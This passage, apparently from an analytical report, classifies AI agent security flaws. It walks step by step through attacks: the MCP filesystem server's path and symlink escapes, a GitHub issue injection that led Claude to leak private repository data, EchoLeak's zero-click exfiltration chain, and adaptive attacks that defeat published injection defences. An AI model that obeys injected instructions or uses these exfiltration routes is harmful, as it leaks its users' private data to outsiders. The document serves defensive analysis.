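Anthropic's filesystem server, a reference implementation for MCP, lets an application such as Claude Desktop read, write and move files on the user's computer. Whoever sets it up lists the directories it may use. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to reach files outside those directories. Beber found and reported both on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

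CVE-2025-53110 is the same mistake as in the email agent's file tool. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server tested whether a requested path began with the text of an allowed directory, so if the user had allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, it would also open `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the same flaw, which the blogger found independently and reported in June. In the post's example, a user who gives Claude access to `/mnt/finance/data` also gives it access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`.

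CVE-2025-53109 involves symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that redirect any program opening them to another file. Beber's demonstration works as follows.

1. An attacker with an ordinary account on the computer creates the folder `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil`. Inside it, the attacker puts a link to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may run commands as an administrator.
2. The attacker asks Claude, which is running on behalf of a more privileged user, to read the link. The link's path begins with the permitted text and passes the prefix check.
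3. The server works out where the link leads, finds that `/etc/sudoers` is outside the allowed directories, and raises an error.
4. The code that catches this error also has the job of handling files that don't exist yet. It checks only the folder containing the link, which passes, and then approves the link's path.
5. The server opens the path, follows the link and returns the contents of `/etc/sudoers`.

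An attacker who can put a link in the allowed directory does not need the badly named folder, so correcting the prefix check alone would have left this second flaw open. Beber also used this flaw to write a file that macOS runs when the user logs in, which launched a program, in this case Calculator.

The advisories confirm the main details. In OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) attributes the first flaw to a prefix that matches an allowed directory (CWE-22, path traversal). OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) attributes the second to links within allowed directories (CWE-59, link following). Both records list 0.6.4 as a fixed version, whereas OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), taken from GitHub's advisory, lists 0.6.3. All three list 2025.7.1, the version users should install. The severity scores differ more, with GitHub's advisory rating the link flaw 7.3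 out of 10 and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rating it 9.6 under an older version of the scoring system. None of these entries attributes the flaws to design or to code, although all describe the exposed files as "unintended".

#### Applying the tests

The policy S is that no tool call may read or change a file outside the allowed directories. For the prefix flaw, the attacker is anyone who can get the model to call the server's tools. For the link flaw, the attacker must also be able to place a link in a folder that the server accepts.

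The README in Glama's copy describes the server after the repair, so it is weak evidence of what the developers intended in March 2025. The vulnerable code is better evidence because, as Beber shows, it contained error messages for a "path outside allowed directories" and a "symlink target outside allowed directories". The developers had evidently planned to refuse both. We can therefore write D as a control that requires the server, before each operation, to find the real location of the requested file and refuse unless it is inside an allowed directory. The code departed from this in both cases.

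A perfect implementation of D would stop both attacks, because it would treat `allow_dir` and `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` as different folders and would not let the code that handles missing files overturn a refusal.

The repair also suggests a coding defect. According to *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the patch by the security company Miggo, the new check confirms that a path is in a true subdirectory of an allowed one. Users kept every function that the design was meant to provide. Embrace The Red adds that Anthropic had rewritten large parts of the server to support roots and included the fix in that rewrite. Someone who looked only at the size of the update might have mistaken it for a redesign.

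Other filesystem servers give mixed results. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026), a server called fast-filesystem-mcp fails to work out where links lead, and *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another that checks the path before following the link. A September 2026 report published by Openwall (2026) described a similar escape from another server. The report also found that two unrelated servers and Anthropic's repaired one all compared real locations, and it concluded that the problem was "not systemic". Programmers often fail to keep this promise, at least where links are involved, but the servers that resist the attack show that they can, which counts against an architectural flaw.

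Replacing the model would make little difference. The server checks the path regardless of what produced it, so a script that sent the same path would get the same file. A more cautious model might not request the file. In one of Beber's tests, Claude compared its access with the list of allowed directories and described the discrepancy as a possible "security vulnerability", but the server had already opened the folder.

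On a data-flow diagram, requests cross a trust boundary when they reach the server. A second boundary lies between the server and the disk, because other users of the computer may be able to put links on the disk. The developers had provided a control for each boundary, and both failed.

Under the definitions above, these flaws are coding defects, because a correct check would have met S without any further protection. They would be design flaws only if S required the server to remain secure after one of its checks had failed. The design can still be criticized for relying on these checks, since the server ran with all its user's permissions and any mistake in a check exposed the user's other files. Model Context Protocol recommends enforcing security through file permissions or an isolated environment, and Glama's copy of the README includes instructions for running the server in a container.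 Those measures would have limited the damage, which is a good reason to add a second layer of protection.

#### The verdict against a faster attacker

The patch also dealt with an attack that D, as written above, does not fully address. Miggo describes an attacker who submits an acceptable path, waits for the server to check it, and replaces the file with a link before the server writes to it. A program can therefore check every file's real location, as D requires, and still write to the wrong place. This is the same trick as the one against xterm.

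D is underspecified against this attacker, because some programs that conform to it leave a gap between the check and the write, and others do not. Anthropic's patch closed the gap. The server now creates a new file only if nothing with that name exists, and it replaces an existing file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it. Renaming replaces the attacker's link instead of following it. A reviewer who regards "check the path, then write to it" as the design would call this a design change, while one who starts from the README would call it an improvement to the code.

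### The same tests on the forwarded discount list

The table compares these results with those for the email agent that sent the team's discount list to a stranger. That agent is hypothetical, so its column shows what each test would find given the design described earlier.

| Test | Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109 | Email agent, forwarded discount list |
|---|---|---|
| Compare code with documented intent | The code accepts paths that its developers meant to refuse | The mail tool makes both checks that the design requires |
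| Imagine a perfect implementation | Both attacks fail | The attack works whenever the model follows the message |
| Examine the repair | A better check, with no loss of promised functions | Withhold the mail tool or require approval for attachments |
| Look at independent products | Some resist the attack and some do not | Agents with the same abilities and no extra control are exposed |
| Replace the model or a component | The model makes no difference, and a correct check stops the attack | Results vary with the model, and there is no faulty component to correct |
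| List the trust at each boundary | A control exists at each boundary and fails | No control establishes who asked for the email |
| Verdict | Implementation vulnerability | Architectural vulnerability |

When a script replaces the model, its call succeeds in both systems, so this test doesn't distinguish them. But the filesystem server could refuse a forbidden request based on the path alone, whereas the mail tool receives the same address and file whether a team member or a stranger wanted the discount list sent. Better code in the mail tool can't distinguish these cases unless the design changes so that the tool is told who wanted the list sent or asks a team member.

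The architectural verdict depends on how the designers described the mail tool. If they required it to send every message with a well-formed address and a valid credential, a programmer who added an approval step would be breaking the design. If they wrote only that the agent "can send email so that it can answer routine enquiries", a programmer could have required approval for attachments and still followed the design, so the correct verdict would be that the design was underspecified. The sales team would need to read the design document before deciding whether the programmer could have prevented the leak.

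## Is prompt injection a coding defect, a design flaw or a property of the model?

The sales team's discount list leaked because the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. The tests in the last section covered what the mail tool did after the model had followed such instructions. Many developers would rather start with the model, because the list would have stayed safe if the model had ignored those instructions. Whether they can rely on a model to do so depends on how it processes text and how far training can change its response.

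### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the end, and repeats. The developers' instructions and the stranger's email form a single sequence and go through the same computation, so any token in either can influence the output.

Scaffolds usually insert markers to show where the developer's text ends and a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give the developer's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and treating them as boundaries is a tendency the model learned in training. As David C puts it, a model has no "data" or "instructions", only the "next token". A file system checks a user's permissions before it opens a file, but nothing in the model makes a similar check before an email influences which tool it calls.

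Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, but programmers can solve it with parameterised queries, the kind of interface that Arce and colleagues recommend. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it processes that text. If the visitor types another command, the database searches for a customer whose name matches what they typed.

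David C warns that security professionals who know this history expect prompt injection to have the same kind of cure. Researchers are trying to detect injected text, train models to put instructions first, and mark which parts of a prompt are data. In his view, all three approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so there may never be a complete fix. An organisation that expects a complete fix may buy a filter and assume the problem is solved. He particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly. He advises organisations to manage prompt injection as a permanent risk and to avoid using language models where they can't tolerate it.

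This is why nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions. We have to measure how often a model will follow them, because a learned tendency may be weak or very strong.

McGraw can call SQL injection a bug because the programmer could have written a safe line of code instead. There is no equivalent safe line for putting an email into a prompt, so prompt injection is rarely a coding defect. It can be one if the design required a control, such as withholding the mail tool, and the programmer left it out.

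News reports sometimes blur this difference. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, attributes four July 2026 attacks on agents to the same underlying flaw. In the first, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension waited for a user to click before running one of its built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail. The attacker didn't need to manipulate the model, and the developers can add the missing check in ordinary code.

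### The GitHub leak of May 2025

GitHub hosts programmers' projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues and files, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used these functions to extract private data from a demonstration account.

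1. The account had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects.
2. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it complained that the author was not widely recognised and suggested reading the README files in all the author's repositories and adding a chapter to the project.
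3. The account's owner asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
4. The model read the attacker's issue and called the server to fetch information from the private repositories.
5. It then opened a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

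By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action before approving it.

No component malfunctioned. The server returned files the owner was entitled to read and opened a pull request the owner was entitled to open. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise notes that the attack used no bug in the server, and that the agent could reach private data because the server worked through the user's account. Invariant Labs first announce a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server", but later explain, more accurately, that the server's code isn't at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. They recommend limiting the agent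 to one repository per session, a rule they enforce with their own product. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a programmer from using the agent for a change that spans two repositories.

#### Imagining a perfect implementation

In this case, the security policy S is that nothing from a private repository may become public unless the owner asks for it. The attacker is anyone who can file an issue. The design D gives the server all the owner's rights and has the client request approval for each call, unless the owner has turned approvals off.

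With approvals on, D contains a control that can stop the attack if the owner reads the pull request before approving it. With approvals off, a program that implemented D perfectly would still leak the data whenever the model followed the instructions in the issue. The analyst should treat the no-approvals setting as part of D, and so class the vulnerability as architectural, because designers offer the setting and many people use it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites usage statistics in which about 20% of new users, and over 40% of experienced ones, let an agent act without any approvals. Blaming the owner for choosing an unsafe setting would instead make the vulnerability what Shirey calls a weakness in operation.

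Someone could instead blame the model by rewriting D to require that the model obey only the owner. Claude 4 Opus would then violate D, and the leak would be an implementation vulnerability in the model. But this classification holds only if someone can build such a model.

#### Swapping the model

Invariant Labs claim that the attack affects any agent that uses the server, whichever model it runs, but the only model they name in their tests is Claude 4 Opus. Zhao and colleagues compared models much more thoroughly, using a similar attack. A web page contained instructions to read a private file and email it to the attacker. The agent had three popular MCP tools, for fetching web pages, reading local files and sending mail through Gmail. Zhao and colleagues tried three wordings of the instructions (forceful, polite and disguised in an encoding called Base64) in five client applications, with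 five trials of each combination. All the clients ran without approvals. The table adds up their results for the six models they named.

| Model | Trials in which the file reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |

The choice of model mattered a great deal, at least for a fixed attack. But even if the trials were independent, zero leaks in 75 trials is consistent with a true success rate of nearly 4%, and these trials used only three wordings.

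The client could matter as well. GPT-4.1 is an exception to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that each model behaves similarly in different clients. In their data, it leaked the file in 9 of 15 trials in Codex, but in none of 15 in either Cline or Cherry Studio. The model and the attack were the same, so something in the scaffold probably affected the result.

### Three places to put the fault

#### The model

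The table above is good evidence that prompt injection is a property of the model. The tools, permissions and attacks stayed the same, and the leak disappeared when a better model replaced the original. Training the model also preserves functions that a design change would remove. For example, an owner can still get help with issues across several repositories if the model learns to recognise a malicious issue.

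Developers can also improve models systematically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that is meant to find vulnerabilities so that OpenAI can train them away before wider release. OpenAI argues that existing methods of searching for weaknesses don't scale, and that its latest models already score near the maximum on common tests. On this view, prompt injection resembles other model errors, and developers can keep reducing it.

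#### The system that gives the model authority

Willison calls the GitHub case an example of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the model could still misbehave, but a stranger could not use it to steal the data. The designers can remove one of them without knowing how the model will respond. The same combination allowed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) recounts that EchoLeak could extract data without any action by the user.

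Invariant Labs add that training cannot cover every deployment's security rules in advance. One programmer may want to publish a README while another wants to keep an identical one private. A model can be very good at detecting suspicious text and still lack the information to determine which programmer's rule applies. David C therefore advises designers to assess the potential harm as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and to use ordinary code to limit what those tools can do.

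However, many useful agents also have the trifecta. An assistant that reads incoming mail, consults private files and sends replies needs all three abilities. Its designers can add restrictions, but the resulting product may be one that few people want. They therefore have a reason to care how easily injected instructions can redirect the model, even if they accept that the fault lies in the system.

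#### The protocol that connected the tools

Zhao and colleagues blame MCP itself. They argue that when models only produced text, the most an attacker could do by injecting instructions was spoil an answer. MCP turned those answers into actions on files, mailboxes and accounts without defining new security boundaries. They say MCP doesn't isolate tools from the text that other tools retrieve, so a web page can influence a later request to read a file. It also doesn't enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The attacker doesn't need a malicious server or to know which tools the victim has installed.

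To find out how common the capabilities needed for this attack are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 easy-to-install MCP servers from three public directories. These servers offered 12,230 tools. The team used a language model to search the tools' descriptions for three capabilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. After three reviewers checked the model's answers, 5,666 potentially risky tools remained. The team then ran the tools in a real client, using prompts that named the tool to use, and checked the logs.

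At least one of three capabilities was confirmed in 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). Of these tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Two could do all three. The true numbers may be higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that were difficult to obtain.

These figures count tools that can be part of an attack, even if the tools themselves contain no flaw. The paper's example of a tool that reads private data is `read_file`, whose purpose is to read files. The 8.7% therefore doesn't measure what share of MCP tools are badly designed.

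In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested complete attacks. They assembled ten chains of three tools, mostly from unrelated servers, and ran each chain ten times in the client Cursor with approvals off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times. The chain that never worked had to scrape a page, look up a work plan and leak the result through the name of a folder in a music collection. The model rarely called tools that had little to do with one another.

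The evidence that the attack works is stronger than the evidence that the protocol is to blame. Zhao and colleagues say that the vulnerability does not originate in "intrinsic flaws in LLMs", but after the model swap they conclude that success depends primarily on the model's reasoning and safety training. Both claims can be true if the attack needs a model that will follow injected instructions and an unrestricted set of tools, which are primitive conditions in Bishop's sense, but then neither is the only root cause. The attack doesn't require MCP either, since an agent with the same three tools built in would have the same weakness. MCP made it easier for users to combine such tools, often without noticing that the combination is dangerous.

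### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

The case for fixing the model depends on whether defences survive an attacker who studies them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model, and the rest target prompt injection.

Most of the original evaluations reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They typically used either static attacks, which are fixed collections of malicious texts written before the defence existed, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on how the defended system responds. In one method, a language model rewrites the most promising attacks over many generations. In another, a model learns to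 write attacks through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The ones aimed at prompt injection failed in instructive ways.

- *Rewording the prompt.* Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful message presented the attacker's steps as a prerequisite for the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task was no help.
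- *Training on known attacks.* Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. The adaptive search reached 96%. StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closest to imitating a parameterised query, and the attacks on it succeeded in every case tested. Attacks on these trained defences mostly worked by imitating the developer's instructions, which shows the practical difference between a separation that a database enforces and one that a model has learned.
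- *Detecting injections.* Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. One message that got through merely claimed that company policy required a file to be deleted whenever someone rescheduled a meeting.
- *Running the agent twice.* MELON repeats each run with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, something in the retrieved text must have caused them. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method. With that knowledge, attackers added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the instructions, and reached 95%.

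Unlike a stranger writing to a sales inbox, the attackers had large computing budgets, and some of their attacks received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. The study also tested each defence separately and in different ways, so the success rates aren't comparable across defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. Their results are still strong evidence that a near-zero score against old attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against new ones.

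Training may still help. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust when researchers generated new attacks during training instead of using a fixed set. OpenAI's self-play follows a similar idea.

The variety of attacks used in training may matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of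 40 for the other copy. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. They built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for discovering new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. According to Help Net Security, standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public test, but attackers who revised their messages about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because an unprotected model had already failed them, so this tests known weak spots. The retrained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, which counts against the worry that resistance must make an agent less useful.

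### How well current models resist

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. One test uses 1,130 attacks from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, selected because they worked on several models. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes helped write a paper describing an earlier round of the competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026).

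A single attack against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among the competitors Anthropic tested, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0%. These are Anthropic's own results on a benchmark it helped to build, so the comparison with competitors needs some caution. The benchmark also uses fixed attacks, and Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on why such tests can give false reassurance.

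Anthropic therefore ran further tests with stronger attackers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting. The safeguards in the last column are separate programs that inspect incoming text and, in the browser test, also block dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
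|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but with repeated attempts the attacker succeeded in nearly a third of the scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

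The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zero in the last row. That result is impressive, particularly since Opus 4.8 without safeguards failed in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios, but Opus 5 achieved it with safeguards. Without them, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios and against Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was as resistant as Opus 5 in the coding test, in 71. Schneier (2026) concludes more carefully in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention remains impossible in the general case, while blocking is getting much better in specific cases.

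Later figures show a similar spread. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. The direct figure is of little use in assessing an agent that reads strangers' emails. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation.

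Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that tests many developers' models itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even the best results may not hold on other tests. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5% on Gray Swan's tracker.

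Buyers often can't compare models' resistance to prompt injection from the developers' documents alone. VentureBeat compared the documents available for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.x. It found that Anthropic covered four kinds of agent task with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave one score for known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection figure.

### What a small success rate implies

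If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than predicted, probably because attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

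An attacker can also target many agents with one message. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.2% follow its instructions, about 200 will be compromised, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the security policy. The sales team's policy allows no unrequested leaks, so if the model is the only safeguard, an agent that follows one malicious message in 500 fails to meet it, as does an agent that follows one in five. The better model makes a leak less likely but doesn't fix the design flaw.

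A company could instead adopt a policy that tolerates some failures, as banks do with card fraud. Suppose it accepts one leak for every 300 malicious emails. The same agent might meet this policy with one model and fail it with another. A design that required only "a language model" would then be underspecified, because it would permit both. The designers could fix it by requiring a model with a certain tested level of resistance to prompt injection. The case for locating the fault in the model is strongest here, since a better model would bring the agent within the policy. But the designers would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model or attackers found a new technique, and the test would have to resemble the attacks the agent faces.

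Those who blame the system would still limit the agent's authority even if the model rarely followed malicious instructions, but the rate affects which limits are worth imposing. If the model followed every malicious email, the sales team would have to withhold the mail tool or approve each message. If it follows one in 500, they might let the agent answer routine enquiries alone and require approval only for replies that contain attachments or text from private files. An attack could still produce an embarrassing reply, but it could not send out the discount list, either as a file or as pasted text, without someone's approval.

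Those who blame the protocol can point to how much the results vary between models. The same MCP server may receive requests from an agent whose model resists nearly every attack and from one whose model follows most of them, and nothing in a well-formed request identifies which kind of agent sent it. A server developer who relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests therefore depends on someone else's choice of model, which can change at any time.

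## Does a successful patch show that the fault was in the code?

A vendor can respond to a prompt injection attack by changing the software around the model, without waiting for a better model. If the attack then stops working, that does not prove the vendor has fixed a bug in the software. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft received a private report of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it on its servers in May, and the flaw was published in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

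### How EchoLeak got data out

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. In outline, the attack works like this:

1. An outsider sends an employee a long email. It has headings on everyday subjects such as leave of absence, and repeats the attacker's instructions under each one. When the employee later asks Copilot about one of these subjects, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, finds the email and adds it to the model's input.
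2. Microsoft checks incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions. The attacker words the instructions as a request to the employee and never mentions AI, so the classifier lets them through.
3. The instructions ask for a web address that contains the most sensitive information available. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but its filter recognises only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and the filter misses that form.
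4. The model writes an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without waiting for a click.
5. Copilot's web page gives the browser a list of domains that may supply images, known as a Content Security Policy. The attacker's domain isn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams is, and one Teams service fetches whatever address it receives. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server, using an address that contains the stolen data.

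The email also asks its reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot doesn't cite it as a source.

### Classifying each link

The security policy S is that nobody outside the company may make Copilot send internal data out. The attacker is anyone who can email an employee.

Adding the email to the model's input is an architectural vulnerability, because Copilot worked as designed when it searched mail from outsiders and combined it with internal files. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. That would change the design, and employees would lose answers that depend on such email.

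The classifier's failure is harder to categorize, because no programmer wrote a faulty line. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data. If the design required the classifier to catch every injection, probably nobody could have built it. If the design required only that a classifier inspect the text, Microsoft met the requirement and the email still got through. Either way, the designers relied on a learned component for something it couldn't be guaranteed to do.

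The link filter looks like a coding defect. As Ravia understands it, the filter was meant to leave only safe addresses, such as internal pages, for the employee to click. A filter that interpreted Markdown the same way Copilot's display did would have done this without removing any promised function. But this verdict depends on Ravia being right about what Microsoft intended. If the requirement mentioned only the usual notation, the programmer followed it and the requirement was at fault.

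Browsers normally load images automatically. Copilot's designers chose to allow images in answers, and they added a list of permitted domains to make this safer.

The browser then enforced the list correctly. The list limits which servers the browser contacts, but not where those servers send the data next. Ravia calls this bypass a "traditional" vulnerability, while Reddy and Gujral label it both server-side request forgery and insecure design. Neither account establishes whether the Teams service was supposed to refuse unfamiliar addresses. If it was, the service had a coding defect, but if it was supposed to fetch any address, the designers of Copilot's page made a mistake by allowing the browser to contact it.

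### Why the whole chain has no single class

EchoLeak needs every link to work. Using ∧ for "and", we can write:

leak = retrieved ∧ undetected ∧ obeyed ∧ unfiltered ∧ loaded ∧ forwarded

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. If Microsoft had corrected the link filter, an observer would have concluded that the fault was in the code. If it had instead stopped Copilot from retrieving outside email, the same observer would have blamed the design. But the unpatched Copilot would have been the same in both cases. A successful patch therefore identifies a condition the attack needed, which Bishop calls a primitive condition, but it doesn't show that the other conditions were sound.

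Public databases tend to give the whole chain one label. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) classifies EchoLeak as command injection (CWE-77). Microsoft's own record, updated in February 2026 and reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, uses the broader category of injection (CWE-74). Both categories concern special characters or other elements that a program should have neutralised. This describes the missed link notation fairly well, but the email that started the attack was ordinary prose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports different severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

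Aim's researchers attribute the attack to "general design flaws" in assistants of this type, but they also describe its main chain as three distinct vulnerabilities. Both descriptions are reasonable because they apply to different links in the chain. Aim sells a product that guards against such attacks, so it has an interest in convincing readers that the problem extends beyond Microsoft.

### Three results of a repair

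"Fixed" can mean at least three things for an agent that leaks data:

- The vendor has closed one exploit. The reported attack fails, but a reworded email or another way of writing the link might succeed. Testers can look for this by varying the attack.
- The vendor has closed one route. Data can't leave by a particular path, whatever the model writes. Testers can replace the model with a script that tries to send data along that path in every form the software accepts.
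- The vendor has removed the class. No outsider's text can make the agent send private data out by any route. A series of failed attacks can't establish this. Testers need either a complete list of the routes or a design that prevents untrusted text from influencing what the agent sends.

### What Microsoft's repair achieved

In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the vulnerability as "fully mitigated" and tells customers they don't need to do anything. We can take this as Microsoft's assurance that the reported attack no longer works, but it doesn't show which links in the attack chain Microsoft changed.

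Reddy and Gujral are more specific, mentioning changes that strip embedded images and links written in the overlooked notation from incoming external content. They also say that Microsoft "reportedly" introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. They relied entirely on public information and didn't reproduce the attack. They include a table of which defences would stop which step of the attack. They call it theoretical in one place and attribute it to "our tests" in another, although they ran no tests.

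If their account is right, these changes have different effects. Stripping links from incoming email stops a message that contains a ready-made link, but an attacker might describe the link in words and have the model write it. Closing the image route would require changing Copilot's answers, its list of permitted domains or the Teams service, and Microsoft may have done this without describing it publicly. Excluding outside email would go further by preventing outsiders from reaching the model that way, but only in the contexts where the option applied.

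The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Microsoft blocked the exploit, and Microsoft may also have closed the route through Teams. Later attacks show that it did not eliminate this class of vulnerability.

In 2026 Microsoft patched SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), another chain of three weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis, the security company that found it, explains in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance that the attack began when a user clicked a link whose address contained the attacker's instructions. TechRadar describes the other two weaknesses as a timing error in how the page handled HTML and a server-side request forgery through Bing. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Excluding outside email from Copilot's searches would not have stopped the instructions, because they arrived in a link and not in a retrieved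 email.

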